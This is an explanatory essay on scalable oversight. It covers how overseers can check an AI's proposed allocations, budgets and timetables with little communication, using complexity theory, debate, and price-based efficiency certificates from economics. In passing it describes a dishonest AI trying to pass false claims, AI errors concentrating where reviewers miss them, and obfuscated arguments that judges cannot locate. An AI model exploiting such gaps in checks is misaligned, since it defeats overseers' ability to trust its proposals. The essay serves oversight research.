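# Checking an AI's allocations and plans with limited human communication and computation

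## What it costs to check a proposal

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot readily judge. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI's behaviour when that behaviour is "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge". One example is when an AI proposes an allocation (which clinic gets which machine, how a city divides its repair money) or a plan (a timetable, a delivery route) and an overseer, who may be one person or a committee, has to approve it. Often the overseer could not have produced the proposal and has no time to read all of it.

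A proposal can be hard to check just because the material behind it is long. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, describe a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports, with one bit per law, which laws the company has broken. The answer is short, but an expert who wants to confirm it directly has to read the records. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of drafting contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so skimming offers little protection. Both groups look for procedures that give a reliable verdict with far less work than redoing the task.

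### Three clinics and 4,096 lines

Suppose an AI assigns three machines to three clinics, one each, and claims that no other assignment would be worth more in total. A machine's value to a clinic depends on the clinic's patients, staff and building, and only the clinic knows it. An overseer with all nine valuations could compare the six possible assignments in a minute, but would first have to ask the clinics for them. Asking for nine is easy. A hundred clinics and a hundred machines would require 10,000 valuations, most of them for machines that the clinic giving the valuation won't get. Economists who studied such problems found that a short list of prices can replace most of these valuations.

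Suppose an AI draws up a budget of 4,096 lines and claims that the total stays under a fixed limit. The overseer can open the supplier's quotation behind each line, so nothing is private, and the arithmetic is simple addition. But at ten seconds a line, reading them all takes more than eleven hours. Spot checks help little if the AI has understated only one large item. That error alone may hide a true total above the limit, and an overseer who opens 100 quotations at random will miss it more than 97% of the time.

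### Four budgets

The clinics and the long budget strain the overseer in different places, so it helps to keep four costs apart.

| Cost | What counts towards it | Three clinics | 4,096 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits the human receives | Everything the overseer reads or hears before the verdict | Up to nine valuations | Up to 4,096 amounts |
| Bits the human sends | Questions, choices, instructions | Which clinic to ask, and about which machine | Twelve bits name any one line |
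| Human computation | Adding, comparing, keeping track | Comparing six totals | One very long sum |
| Human judgements | Questions that only a person can settle | What a machine is worth to a clinic | Whether a quotation is reasonable |

The communication cost is the number of bits received plus the number sent. Computation and judgement are counted separately because a trusted program can do the adding, but nobody has a trusted program for deciding whether a quotation is reasonable. This is why the "verifier" in much of the theoretical literature is an algorithm that runs on the overseer's behalf and occasionally asks a person a question.

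Researchers measure the work of checking a proposal in different ways. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must inspect but not the length of the full transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras report the AI's running time, the verifier's running time and the number of human judgements for each protocol. Guan and colleagues add the total communication and the number of rounds, where a round is one exchange of question and answer. A procedure can do very well on one measure and poorly on another. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of the human, the verifier of Guan and colleagues needed about 76 judgements, while redoing the largest computation would have taken about 67 million. But the verifier saved running time only on computations with more than about seven million judgements; redoing smaller ones was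 faster than checking them.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a conference timetable as its running example. An AI proposes the timetable and claims that it has no conflicts, meaning that every session falls within the recorded availability of its speakers and its room, and no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. If the conference has 30 sessions and ten time slots, there are 10^30 ways to assign sessions to slots, even before rooms are considered. Checking a finished timetable takes at most 465 comparisons, 30 for availability and 435 for pairs of sessions. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, a single comparison is enough to reject the timetable.

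The finished timetable is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim without finding the answer again. It shows that a conflict-free timetable exists, but it is no evidence that this timetable is the best one. Researchers disagree about how many real tasks are this easy to check.

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. "Do these 4,096 amounts add up to less than the limit?" is in P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the true answer is no, no certificate will pass the check. "Can these sessions fit into ten slots without a conflict?" is in NP. Everything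 in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. No one knows whether the two classes are the same, and the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

The gap between finding and checking may be narrower than most specialists assumed, though. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic announced proofs that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard NP problem of satisfying a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new exponent as a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). This exponent is smaller than cn for large n, but the running time still grows far faster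 than any polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains unresolved. The blogger had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

The episode is itself an example of people checking a proof they did not find. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, but this version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Three complexity theorists are helping to organise an independent review. One of them, Russell Impagliazzo, told AFP that AI now looked set to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least "until next year" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

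### Completeness, soundness and interaction

A checking procedure is complete if an honest AI can always get a correct claim through it. It is sound if a false claim fails, either always or with a stated probability, however cleverly the AI answers. An overseer can get perfect completeness by approving everything, or perfect soundness by rejecting everything. The conference organiser gets both by making all 465 comparisons. Checking only one requirement, chosen at random, keeps completeness perfect but leaves soundness very weak, since a timetable with one conflict passes with probability 464/465.

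Weak soundness can often be fixed by repeating the check. A false claim that passes one run a third of the time will pass ten independent runs only about once in 59,000 tries, while a correct claim that always passes the check will still pass all ten.

In an interactive protocol, the AI and the overseer exchange messages, so the AI does not have to hand over everything at the start. The overseer can choose each question after hearing the previous answer, preferably with some randomness so that the AI cannot prepare for it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid. Here, the prover is the AI.

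Interaction matters because some questions have no known short certificate. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a capped number of turns. A winning strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make at each turn, so writing it out takes exponentially many pages. A computer can still settle the question with modest memory by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the space. The class PSPACE holds the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains NP because a machine can try every certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE claim by questioning a single prover of unlimited power.

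*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the complexity classes P, NP and PSPACE to three levels of help for a human judge. P corresponds to a person answering the question directly, and NP to a person judging an answer that a machine has found. PSPACE corresponds to a person judging a debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides through a long exchange of moves and countermoves. Irving and colleagues present the correspondence as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

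### Human judgement as a black box

The classical theorems assume an exact written definition of correctness. Given such a definition, checking can take very little work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that certificates for any NP problem can be encoded so that a verifier who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of catching a false one. But no one has written an exact definition of a reasonable quotation or a fair contract clause.

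Theorists therefore model the person as an oracle, a box that answers questions but that nobody can see inside. Each question to the oracle is called a query. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the human-judgement oracle is a function that takes a question u, written as a string of bits, and returns 0 or 1. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also treat a version with random answers, because a person may answer the same question differently the second time. In their account of training, the AI uses what it has learned to predict how a person would answer, and only the verifier's queries take a real person's time.

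The three-bit result and Shamir's theorem both fail when the computation includes a black box. Chen and colleagues, following a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, explain why no general substitute with a single prover exists. If the final answer depends on thousands of oracle answers, none predictable from the others, and one wrong answer is enough to change the result, then a verifier who skips any of them might miss the wrong one. The 4,096-line budget has this problem if each quotation needs a human opinion and one bad quotation ruins the plan. An overseer can avoid the problem by having a second AI point to the bad line, or by using the method only for conclusions that a few wrong answers wouldn't change.

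The oracle model also treats the human's judgements as correct by definition, which is doubtful in practice. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which the human carries out checks and may make mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a harsher objection about "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that optimisation pressure leaves an AI's mistakes concentrated among the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is right, a bound on the number of queries is of little use for such tasks, because asking the same flawed oracle more often will not correct its judgement.

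### How much reliability an hour of human effort buys

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that the more central case for scalable oversight is AIs taking so many actions that people lack the resources to study each one closely, even though they could understand any one of them with enough study. People often picture a different case, in which the AI is so advanced that no human could ever understand what it is doing. A commenter gave the example of an AI that fixes a bug, tests the fix and submits the new code. A reviewer can go through the full record of what the AI did, but somebody has to decide how often that is worth the time.

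On this view, a good label (a rating, or a preference between two proposals) can be obtained but is expensive, and each action gets an oversight budget. If larger models learn more from each example, it may be better to train them on far fewer labels and spend far more on each, a possibility Shlegeris thought people often neglect. He also separated throughput from latency. A review team may produce too few verdicts for its money, or it may produce enough of them but too late, while the AI waits for permission to act.

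Any protocol can then be judged by how much reliability it provides per unit of human effort. To make reliability exact, Zhang and colleagues require a review to accept a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least 1 − γ. Suppose δ is 5 per cent for the timetable with 465 requirements. If every bad timetable broke at least one requirement in twenty, 59 random checks would be enough. If a bad timetable may break only one of the 465, the organiser needs 1,392 random draws, about three times the work of checking the whole list once. The same amount of random checking is therefore far more likely to catch widespread errors than a single well-placed one.

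Those figures assume an organiser who never makes a mistake. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, the first failed check ends the review, so every extra check is another chance to reject a good timetable by mistake. If the organiser carries out each check correctly nine times in ten, the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 66, and the guaranteed minimum chance that a correct timetable is accepted drops to about one in a thousand. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that chance is 94 per cent. Extra checks are not worthwhile unless each one is simple enough to get right almost every time.

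Shlegeris acknowledged that the quantitative view has a limit. Some actions are so subtle that overseeing just one would cost more than the entire AI project, and at that point there is no difference between too expensive and impossible. He doubted that this would often be true of the first transformative AIs, which he expected to be not much smarter than people. Irving agreed with the quantitative picture in a comment, but said the difficulty is not purely quantitative for obfuscated arguments. These contain a flaw that neither side of a debate can feasibly locate, so the judge may never learn where to look.

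## Prices as proof that an allocation is efficient

Economists call an allocation efficient if no other allocation has a higher total value. The AI in the clinic example can prove that its assignment is efficient by posting three prices, even though the overseer knows none of the valuations.

### The three clinics, solved

Clinic A values machines 1, 2 and 3 at 10, 6 and 3. Clinic B values them at 8, 7 and 2, and clinic C at 5, 5 and 4. The AI gives machine 1 to A, machine 2 to B and machine 3 to C, for a total value of 21, and posts prices of 4, 2 and 0. Each clinic subtracts the prices from its own valuations and says whether the machine it was assigned is its best choice at these prices.

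| Clinic | Machine in the proposal | Machine 1, less 4 | Machine 2, less 2 | Machine 3, less 0 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

If all three clinics answer yes, no other assignment has a higher total value. Each yes confirms that the clinic cannot do better, after subtracting prices, than it does under the proposal. Suppose another assignment has total value T. Adding up the three clinics, T minus the total price is at most 21 minus the total price. Both assignments hand out the same three machines, so the total price is 6 in each case, and T is at most 21. The proof works even if the clinics never pay anything.

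A worse assignment would fail the check. Suppose the AI gave machine 2 to A and machine 1 to B, for a total of 18. A would say yes only if machine 1 cost at least 4 more than machine 2, and B would say yes only if machine 1 cost at most 1 more, so no prices would satisfy both. The check is sound against a dishonest AI as long as the clinics answer truthfully. It is also complete, because supporting prices always exist for an efficient assignment when each participant gets a single item.

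With three clinics and three machines, a full report takes nine valuations, while the check takes three prices and three one-bit answers. With a hundred of each, the check takes 100 prices and 100 answers instead of 10,000 valuations, provided that all the clinics can read the same posted list. Each clinic must still consider all hundred machines, but it can dismiss most of them without working out their exact value.

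*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) describes a standard auction that finds these prices approximately. All prices start at zero. A bidder without an item names the one it likes best at current prices and takes it from whoever holds it, and that item's price rises by a small step. The auction stops when no bidder without an item wants to take one at current prices. An AI with a good estimate of the valuations could skip the auction and post prices itself. If its estimate is badly off, some clinic will say that it prefers a different assignment at those prices.

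The three yeses show that no assignment beats the proposal, but they do not show that the proposal is worth 21. To confirm the total, the overseer needs three more numbers, one from each clinic. *Social Surplus Maximization in Sponsored Search Auctions Requires Communication* (Evren, 2023) studies a case where checking a claim about the total takes a lot of communication. A website sells advertising slots, and each bidder has a single number, its value per click. The best allocation obviously gives the highest bidder the most-clicked slot, and so on down. But finding out whether the best total reaches some threshold takes almost as much communication as having the bidders send every bid. With 100 slots and 64-bit bids, sending every bid would take 6,400 bits, and Evren's formula gives a minimum of about 5,000.

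### How few numbers an economy needs

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect everything people know about their own circumstances, and that prices summarise what people need to know to coordinate. Leonid Hurwicz formalised this idea mathematically, followed by Mount and Reiter in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974). A message space is the set of all messages a procedure might have to announce, and its size is the number of real numbers needed to specify one message.

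Hurwicz, and Mount and Reiter, studied an economy in which N people share L infinitely divisible goods. Preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In a Walrasian equilibrium, each good has one price, and each person gets their favourite basket among those they could afford by selling what they started with. To verify such an equilibrium, an announcer posts the prices and the allocation, and each person checks only their own part. According to Segal (2006), Hurwicz and Mount and Reiter showed that no continuous procedure can verify efficiency with fewer numbers than this one uses.

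The minimum is N(L − 1) numbers. The announcer needs L − 1 prices, because only relative prices matter. The allocation takes another (N − 1)(L − 1) numbers, since the last person gets whatever is left and the amount of each person's last good follows from their budget. With 100 people and 50 goods, the total is 4,900 numbers, of which 4,851 describe the allocation and 49 are prices, so the proof adds about one per cent to the length of the proposal.

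Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, gives a short argument that fewer numbers are not enough. Suppose each of N people spends a fixed share of their income on each of L goods. Each person has L − 1 free shares, so describing such an economy takes N(L − 1) numbers. No two of these economies share an equilibrium, unless someone goes without some good entirely. A procedure with fewer numbers would therefore have to use the same message for two economies that need different ones.

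The continuity condition is needed because a single real number can encode several others. Someone could pack 0.25 and 0.71 into 0.2751 by alternating their digits, and then claim to have sent one number. The condition rules this out because an error of 0.0001 in the packed number becomes an error of 0.01 in one of the originals. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, found that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he considered best, but fails under others.

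This early work is of little use to an overseer assigning three machines, because machines are indivisible and the continuity condition rules out procedures that announce indivisible allocations. The work also leaves open whether a better procedure could prove efficiency without prices.

### Why every proof contains prices

Suppose the AI doesn't mention prices. It asks clinic A whether machine 1 is worth at least 2 more to it than machine 2, and asks clinic B whether machine 1 is worth at most 2 more. Both say yes, since the difference is 4 for A and 1 for B. If the clinics swapped machines, A would lose at least 2 and B would gain at most 2, so a swap cannot raise the total value. The 2 in both questions is still the difference between the prices of 4 and 2.

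Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that this always happens. In their model, each participant privately knows what every possible allocation is worth to them and can trade value for money at a constant rate, so an efficient allocation is one with the highest total value. An oracle who knows everyone's valuations announces a message, and each participant accepts or rejects it based only on their own valuations. If everybody accepts, an outsider who knows none of the valuations must be able to conclude that the allocation is efficient. Whatever the valuations are, the oracle must have some message that everybody would accept.

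Prices in this model may differ from person to person, and they may apply to whole allocations instead of single items. Write v_i(k) for the value of allocation k to participant i, and p_i(k) for the price that i faces for it. The prices support k if two conditions hold for every other allocation k′:

- v_i(k) − p_i(k) ≥ v_i(k′) − p_i(k′) for every participant i, so that k is everyone's best choice after prices.
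- The sum of p_i(k) over all participants is at least the sum of p_i(k′), so that no other allocation would bring in more revenue.

Adding the two conditions cancels the prices and shows that the total value of k is at least as high as that of k′, which generalizes the clinic proof.

The harder direction is to extract prices from an arbitrary message that proves k efficient. Everyone's price for k is zero. Each participant's price for k′ is the most they could gain by moving from k to k′ under any valuation with which they would accept the message. No participant who accepts the message can prefer k′ to k at these prices, so the first condition holds.

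The second condition holds because the participants decide separately whether to accept the message. Each of them could have the valuation that gives them their largest gain, all at the same time, and everyone would still accept. The message has to prove k efficient in that case too, so the largest gains cannot add up to more than zero. Those gains are the prices of k′, so the prices of k′ add up to no more than the prices of k, which total zero.

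The outsider can therefore work out supporting prices from any valid proof of efficiency, even if the proof doesn't mention them. This means that the shortest possible proof is the shortest sufficient list of supporting prices. Nisan and Segal assume that participants tell the truth, so the result does not depend on prices giving anyone an incentive.

### When items are worth more together

A price for each item is often not enough to prove that an allocation is efficient. Suppose there are two machines. Clinic D can use them only as a pair, which it values at 3. Clinic E needs just one, either of them, and values it at 2. The efficient allocation gives both machines to D. E will accept getting nothing only if each machine costs at least 2, but then the pair costs at least 4, which is more than it is worth to D.

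Prices for bundles solve the problem. Suppose D must pay 2.5 for the pair or 0.5 for one machine, and E must pay 2 for either machine or for both. D prefers the pair, E is content with nothing, and no other division of the machines brings in more than the 2.5 that D pays. But the AI must set a separate price for each bundle and each clinic. With 20 items there are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty bundles, and with 30 items there are more than a billion.

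Nisan and Segal proved that the long list is unavoidable in the worst case, even with only two participants. Their argument pairs each valuation with a mirror image, chosen so that every division of the items has the same total value. For D, the mirror image is a clinic that values one machine at 3 and both at 3. Every division between D and this clinic is then worth 3, so the supporting price of each bundle must equal D's valuation of it plus a constant. Each possible valuation therefore needs its own list of prices, and a certificate has to be as long as a complete description of one participant's valuation.

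An overseer might accept an allocation that is less than the best. If the seller auctions all the items as one lot to the highest bidder, the allocation always achieves at least 1/N of the highest possible total value for N participants, or half for two. The table evaluates Nisan and Segal's lower-bound formulas for 20 items.

| Valuations that the certificate must be able to handle | Exact efficiency | Near efficiency with two participants |
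|---|---|---|
| Any, if extra items never lower a bundle's value | 1,048,575 numbers | 184,756 bits to guarantee more than half of the best total |
| An item adds less, or no more, the more items one already has | 184,755 numbers | 184,755 bits to guarantee more than 97.5 per cent |
| Only the number of items matters | 20 numbers | About 55 bits to guarantee more than 99 per cent |
| Items are substitutes | 20 numbers | No lower bound given |

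In the last row, the "substitutes" condition roughly means that a higher price for one item never makes a participant want less of another. Clinics that want one machine each satisfy it, which is why three prices were enough for them. The exact certificate for diminishing returns, in the second row, is more than 9,000 times longer, even though that condition sounds almost as mild. With diminishing returns, the seller can still guarantee half of the best total using 20 numbers per participant, by offering the items one at a time and giving each to whoever gains most from adding it.

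With 20 items, the 184,756 bits take up about 23 kilobytes, which is a small file for a computer but would take a person a long time to read. With 40 items, the same formula gives about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal calculated would take an average typist 164 years to enter.

For more than two participants, the bound on near efficiency is weaker. With N participants and L items, guaranteeing more than 1/N of the best total takes at least ln 2 · exp(L/(2N²) − 2 ln N) bits. For three participants and 20 items, this is less than one bit, so the bound rules out nothing. It becomes large only when there are many more items than participants, reaching about 1.3 million bits for three participants and 300 items. When there are many participants, simple procedures guarantee more than the single lot does. Nisan and Segal describe one, adapted from Lehmann and colleagues, that guarantees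 1/√L of the best total. For 20 items that is 22 per cent, whereas the single lot guarantees only 10 per cent with ten participants.

### Putting an AI in the oracle's place

Every lower bound in the table, and the one for more than two participants, holds even when an all-knowing oracle supplies the certificate. Nisan and Segal introduced the oracle as a mathematical convenience, because if it cannot prove an answer briefly, participants who have to find the answer themselves cannot do so with brief communication either. Their theorems suggest, though they do not claim this themselves, that an AI proposing an allocation is in the same position as the oracle. If so, greater intelligence would not shorten the certificate. An AI that knew every valuation would still have to announce the bundle prices, because the overseer does not know the valuations and each participant can confirm only their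 own.

A knowledgeable AI can save people the search for an allocation. Segal gives an example with two managers who must pick two of 3,000 workers for a task. The first manager knows which workers share a language, and the second knows which 2,001 are suitable. A suitable pair with a common language always exists, and naming it takes 24 bits. The first manager can then confirm that the two share a language, and the second that both are suitable. Without an oracle to name the pair, the managers must exchange a number of bits that grows in proportion to the number of workers.

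The bounds describe the worst case, so in a particular case the AI may still find simple item prices that support its proposal. An overseer could require a short certificate and treat any proposal without one as unproven. This check is sound but incomplete, because some efficient proposals will fail it. If the overseer instead assumes that the valuations are of a convenient kind, Nisan and Segal think whoever proposes the auction design should justify that assumption. For an AI's proposal, that would be the AI.

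Another way around this limit is to accept a small chance of error. In Nisan and Segal's model, the oracle makes one announcement, and unanimous acceptance must prove with certainty that the allocation is efficient. They do not analyse an oracle that answers random follow-up questions. They show that, for some probability distributions over valuations, even a good result on average takes exponentially many bits, but they state these theorems for participants communicating among themselves, not for an oracle. They also do not claim that the distributions are realistic.

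### Stability, consent and other aims

An overseer might have aims other than the highest total value. Segal extended the theory to aims that need no money by replacing prices with budget sets. A budget set is a list of options that a participant compares with the proposal, and the participant accepts the proposal if nothing on the list is better for them. Prices are a compact way of writing such lists, since they determine what each person can afford.

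Suppose a committee of three must choose among 1,000 options, one of which is to change nothing. The AI proposes an option and claims that every member likes it at least as well as no change, and that no other option would be better for all three. To prove this, the AI assigns each rejected option to one member, who confirms that it is no better for them than the proposal. Naming the proposal takes 10 bits. If the members may rank the options in any way, certifying it takes 1,592 bits, and by Segal's result no shorter certificate is enough in the worst case.

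A matching of workers to firms is much easier to check. A matching is stable if no firm and group of workers would all rather leave it and work together. For each firm and each worker it does not employ, the certificate picks one of the two. If it picks the worker, the worker confirms that they would not rather join the firm. If it picks the firm, the firm confirms that it would not want the worker, alone or in combination with the other workers for whom it was picked. With 10 firms and 20 workers, this takes at most 200 bits, plus about 70 to state the matching. For one firm to rank every possible group of workers would take about 19 million bits.

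Segal also identified the aims for which any proof must reveal budget sets, namely those that satisfy a condition called intersection monotonicity. Take a set of possible preferences for each person, and suppose option x is right for every combination of preferences drawn from these sets. For each person, list the options ranked no higher than x under every preference in that person's set. The condition requires x to remain right whenever everyone still ranks x at least as high as everything on their list. Segal's proof of this result uses the lists as the budget sets, much as Nisan and Segal's proof uses the largest gains as the prices.

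Efficiency, near efficiency, stability and freedom from envy all satisfy the condition, but some rules do not. For example, a rule might allow x whenever a person finds x at least as good as y or at least as good as z. The person can prove that x is allowed by truthfully saying that at least one of these comparisons holds, without saying which one and without revealing a budget set.

### False answers, neighbours and fairness

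Clinic B gets machine 2 but would rather have machine 1, which it values at 8. If no money changes hands, B may falsely say no and hope for a better proposal. Segal points out that the certificate does not specify what happens after a rejection, so it cannot by itself make honesty worthwhile.

Nisan and Segal address this with payments. Each clinic receives the sum of what the others report their machines are worth to them, so its own gain equals the total for all three. It then has no reason to lie as long as the others are honest. To recover the cost, each clinic pays a fee equal to the highest total the others could have reached without it. In the example, A ends up paying 2, B pays 1 and C pays nothing, and these amounts are also supporting prices. The payments do not protect against clinics that lie together. Honest reporting can also require more communication. Reiter and Reichelstein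 (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, showed this for one way of securing honest reporting, but Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, found that using several stages of messages can drastically reduce the communication needed.

Honest mistakes do less damage. If each clinic misjudges its best choice by at most 1, the same addition as before shows that the total is at most 3 below the best possible total.

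The check also leaves out costs to people who aren't asked. Suppose machine 1 is noisy, and running it at clinic A would cost the neighbours 5. All three clinics still say yes, but the proposal is now worth only 16, while giving machine 2 to A and machine 1 to B would be worth 18. The clinic proof assumed that each participant cares only about their own items and that nobody else is affected.

An overseer who knows about the noise can charge A an extra 5 for machine 1. A then rejects the original proposal, and the AI can prove that the better one is efficient with prices of 2, 2 and 0. Nisan and Segal's main theorem also covers participants who care about the whole allocation, but the certificates can become enormous. Ten machines can be assigned to ten clinics, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. If each clinic may have any preferences over these assignments, the certificate requires more than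 32 million numbers by Segal's formula. The overseer cannot learn from the prices that the neighbours exist, so a person has to decide who counts as a participant before the check begins.

An efficient allocation may be grossly unfair. Segal notes that giving everything to one person is Pareto efficient and takes no communication to verify, so he has to exclude such allocations by assumption before he can derive the minimum of N(L − 1) numbers. When efficiency means the highest total value measured in money, a clinic with rich patients may get a machine simply because it can offer more.

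An overseer who cares about fairness can also ask for a certificate of it. Segal's theory covers envy-free allocations, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share, and combinations of aims, such as efficiency together with envy-freeness. In the clinic example, if the clinics actually pay 4, 2 and 0, their three yes answers prove that no clinic envies another. If they pay nothing, B envies A, and C envies both A and B. No reassignment would remove all envy, because A and B both want machine 1 most and only one can have it.

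## Fewer messages: rounds, coarse reports and agreement on aims

An AI can post good prices only if it already has a fair idea of what people want. If it doesn't, it has to ask them. How much they must tell it depends on whether they answer once or over several rounds, and whether they give exact values or rough ones. They may also disagree about what the AI should aim for, and settling that takes more messages.

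### Asking once or in rounds

Dobzinski and colleagues compare two ways of gathering what people know. In a simultaneous protocol, everyone sends the planner one message without seeing anyone else's, and the planner then decides. In an interactive protocol, everyone sends messages over several rounds. The comparison formalizes Hayek's argument, with the simultaneous protocol representing central planning and the interactive one representing a market.

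Their simpler setting has n people and n items. Each person needs one item and will accept any item on a private list, and the planner wants to satisfy as many people as possible. Sending a full list takes n bits, one for each item. If each person may send only l bits, no one-shot protocol without randomness can guarantee more than a fraction (8l + 4 log n)/n of the largest possible number of matches. With a million people, a million items and 1,000 bits from each person, this limit is less than one per cent.

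The proof starts from a case in which everyone has the same short list of wanted items, so the planner can satisfy only a few people. Because a huge number of different lists fit the same short message, Dobzinski and colleagues can change the lists without changing any messages, so that a large share of people could now get something they want. The planner receives the same messages and therefore hands out the items in the same way, so most items go to people whose new lists don't include them.

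Randomness helps a little. If each person names one random item from their list, the planner can expect to reach about 1/√n of the maximum, which is a thousandth when n is a million. This fraction and those below leave out constant factors. More rounds help much more. With k rounds, and about 20 bits per person in each round, the planner can reach 1/n^(1/(k+1)) of the maximum. For the same n, that is a hundredth with two rounds and a tenth with five.

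Dobzinski and colleagues get close to the maximum by speeding up the auction that finds prices for single items. In the usual version, bidders act one at a time, and the auction may need n/ε steps to come within a fraction ε of the best result. In the faster version, all bidders without an item simultaneously name a random favourite at current prices. This takes on the order of log n/ε² rounds. For a million bidders and an ε of 0.1, it takes roughly 2,000 rounds instead of ten million steps.

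Interaction helps because a person who answers only once doesn't know which items other people want. They can't describe their whole list in 20 bits, so they may use the bits to name an item that thousands of others have also named. After a few rounds, the prices show which items are contested, and the person can use the next 20 bits to name one that is still available. Debate between AIs also relies on interaction.

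In the second setting, people value bundles of items, and two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. With m items, no one-shot protocol can guarantee much more than 1/m^(1/4) of the best total value unless the messages are exponentially long. The best one-shot protocol that Dobzinski and colleagues found guarantees about 1/m^(1/3). For 10,000 items, these fractions are 1/10 and about 1/22. Interactive protocols with messages of manageable length can guarantee half. The lower bounds cover only a single round, and the most that k rounds could achieve is an open question.

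All of these are worst-case guarantees. Dobzinski and colleagues cite an earlier result that when people's valuations are independent and come from known distributions, a single round of bids on separate items achieves half of the best total value on average. A planner who knows roughly what valuations to expect can therefore ask people for much less information.

### One or two bits from each person

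*Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) shows how little people need to say when there is only one item to allocate. Suppose two clinics want the same machine, and each clinic's value for it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A planner who knew both values would choose the clinic with the higher one, for an average value of 2/3. Choosing a clinic at random gives an average of 1/2.

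With one yes-or-no answer from each clinic, the average rises to 35/54, or about 0.648. Clinic A says whether its value is above 1/3, and clinic B says whether its value is above 2/3.

| A's answer | B's answer | Probability | Who gets the machine | Average value to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2/9 | B | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/9 | B | 5/6 |
| Yes | No | 4/9 | A | 2/3 |
| Yes | Yes | 2/9 | B | 5/6 |

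Each threshold depends on the other. When B says no, the machine is worth 1/3 to B on average, so A should get it only if it is worth more than 1/3 to A. When A says yes, the machine is worth 2/3 to A on average, so B should get it only if it is worth more than 2/3 to B.

If each clinic can choose among k messages, it reports which of k intervals its value falls in, and the average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k². For the two clinics, the same calculation gives a loss of exactly 1/(6(2k − 1)²). The loss is 2.8 per cent of the best average with one bit per clinic, 0.5 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three.

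The best rule treats the clinics differently, even though nothing distinguishes them in advance. B wins whenever both give the same answer. The best rule that treats them alike averages only 0.625, so an overseer who insists on equal treatment gives up some value. If n bidders each send one bit, and their values are spread evenly as before, the loss falls like 1/n when the rule can treat bidders differently and like (log n)/n when it must treat them alike.

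Extra rounds add little in these auctions. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that a one-shot auction can match any auction with several rounds if each of the n bidders sends a message n times as long. In the matching problem, however, a protocol without interaction can require exponentially more communication.

The average loss is small, but the loss in a single case can be large. If the machine is worth 1 to A and 0.67 to B, both say yes and B gets it, which wastes a third of the value. An AI that sets the thresholds also has to know how values are distributed, and an overseer who cannot check that knowledge cannot be sure that the average loss is small.

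### A short message to a large population

*Coordination Complexity* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2018) reverses the direction of communication. A coordinator who already knows what everybody wants broadcasts one public message, and each person then chooses an action using only that message and their own private information. The coordination complexity of a problem is the length of the shortest message that leads everyone to a nearly optimal result.

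Suppose the coordinator must match a million people to 50 types of goods in limited supply. Writing out who gets what would take about 5.6 million bits. For n people and k types of goods, the method of Cummings and colleagues needs a message of about k log n bits, or roughly 1,000 here. Most of the saving disappears when every item is different, because one-to-one matching needs a message that grows in proportion to n.

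The short message is essentially a list of prices, one for each type of good. Ordinary prices would not be enough, because many people may be indifferent between two goods at those prices and all choose the same one. Cummings and colleagues therefore add a small term to the objective that gives the problem a single best solution, and publish the prices for the altered problem. The method works because they accept a slightly worse result. Calsamiglia's earlier work, which did not allow approximation, found that the message must grow with the number of buyers.

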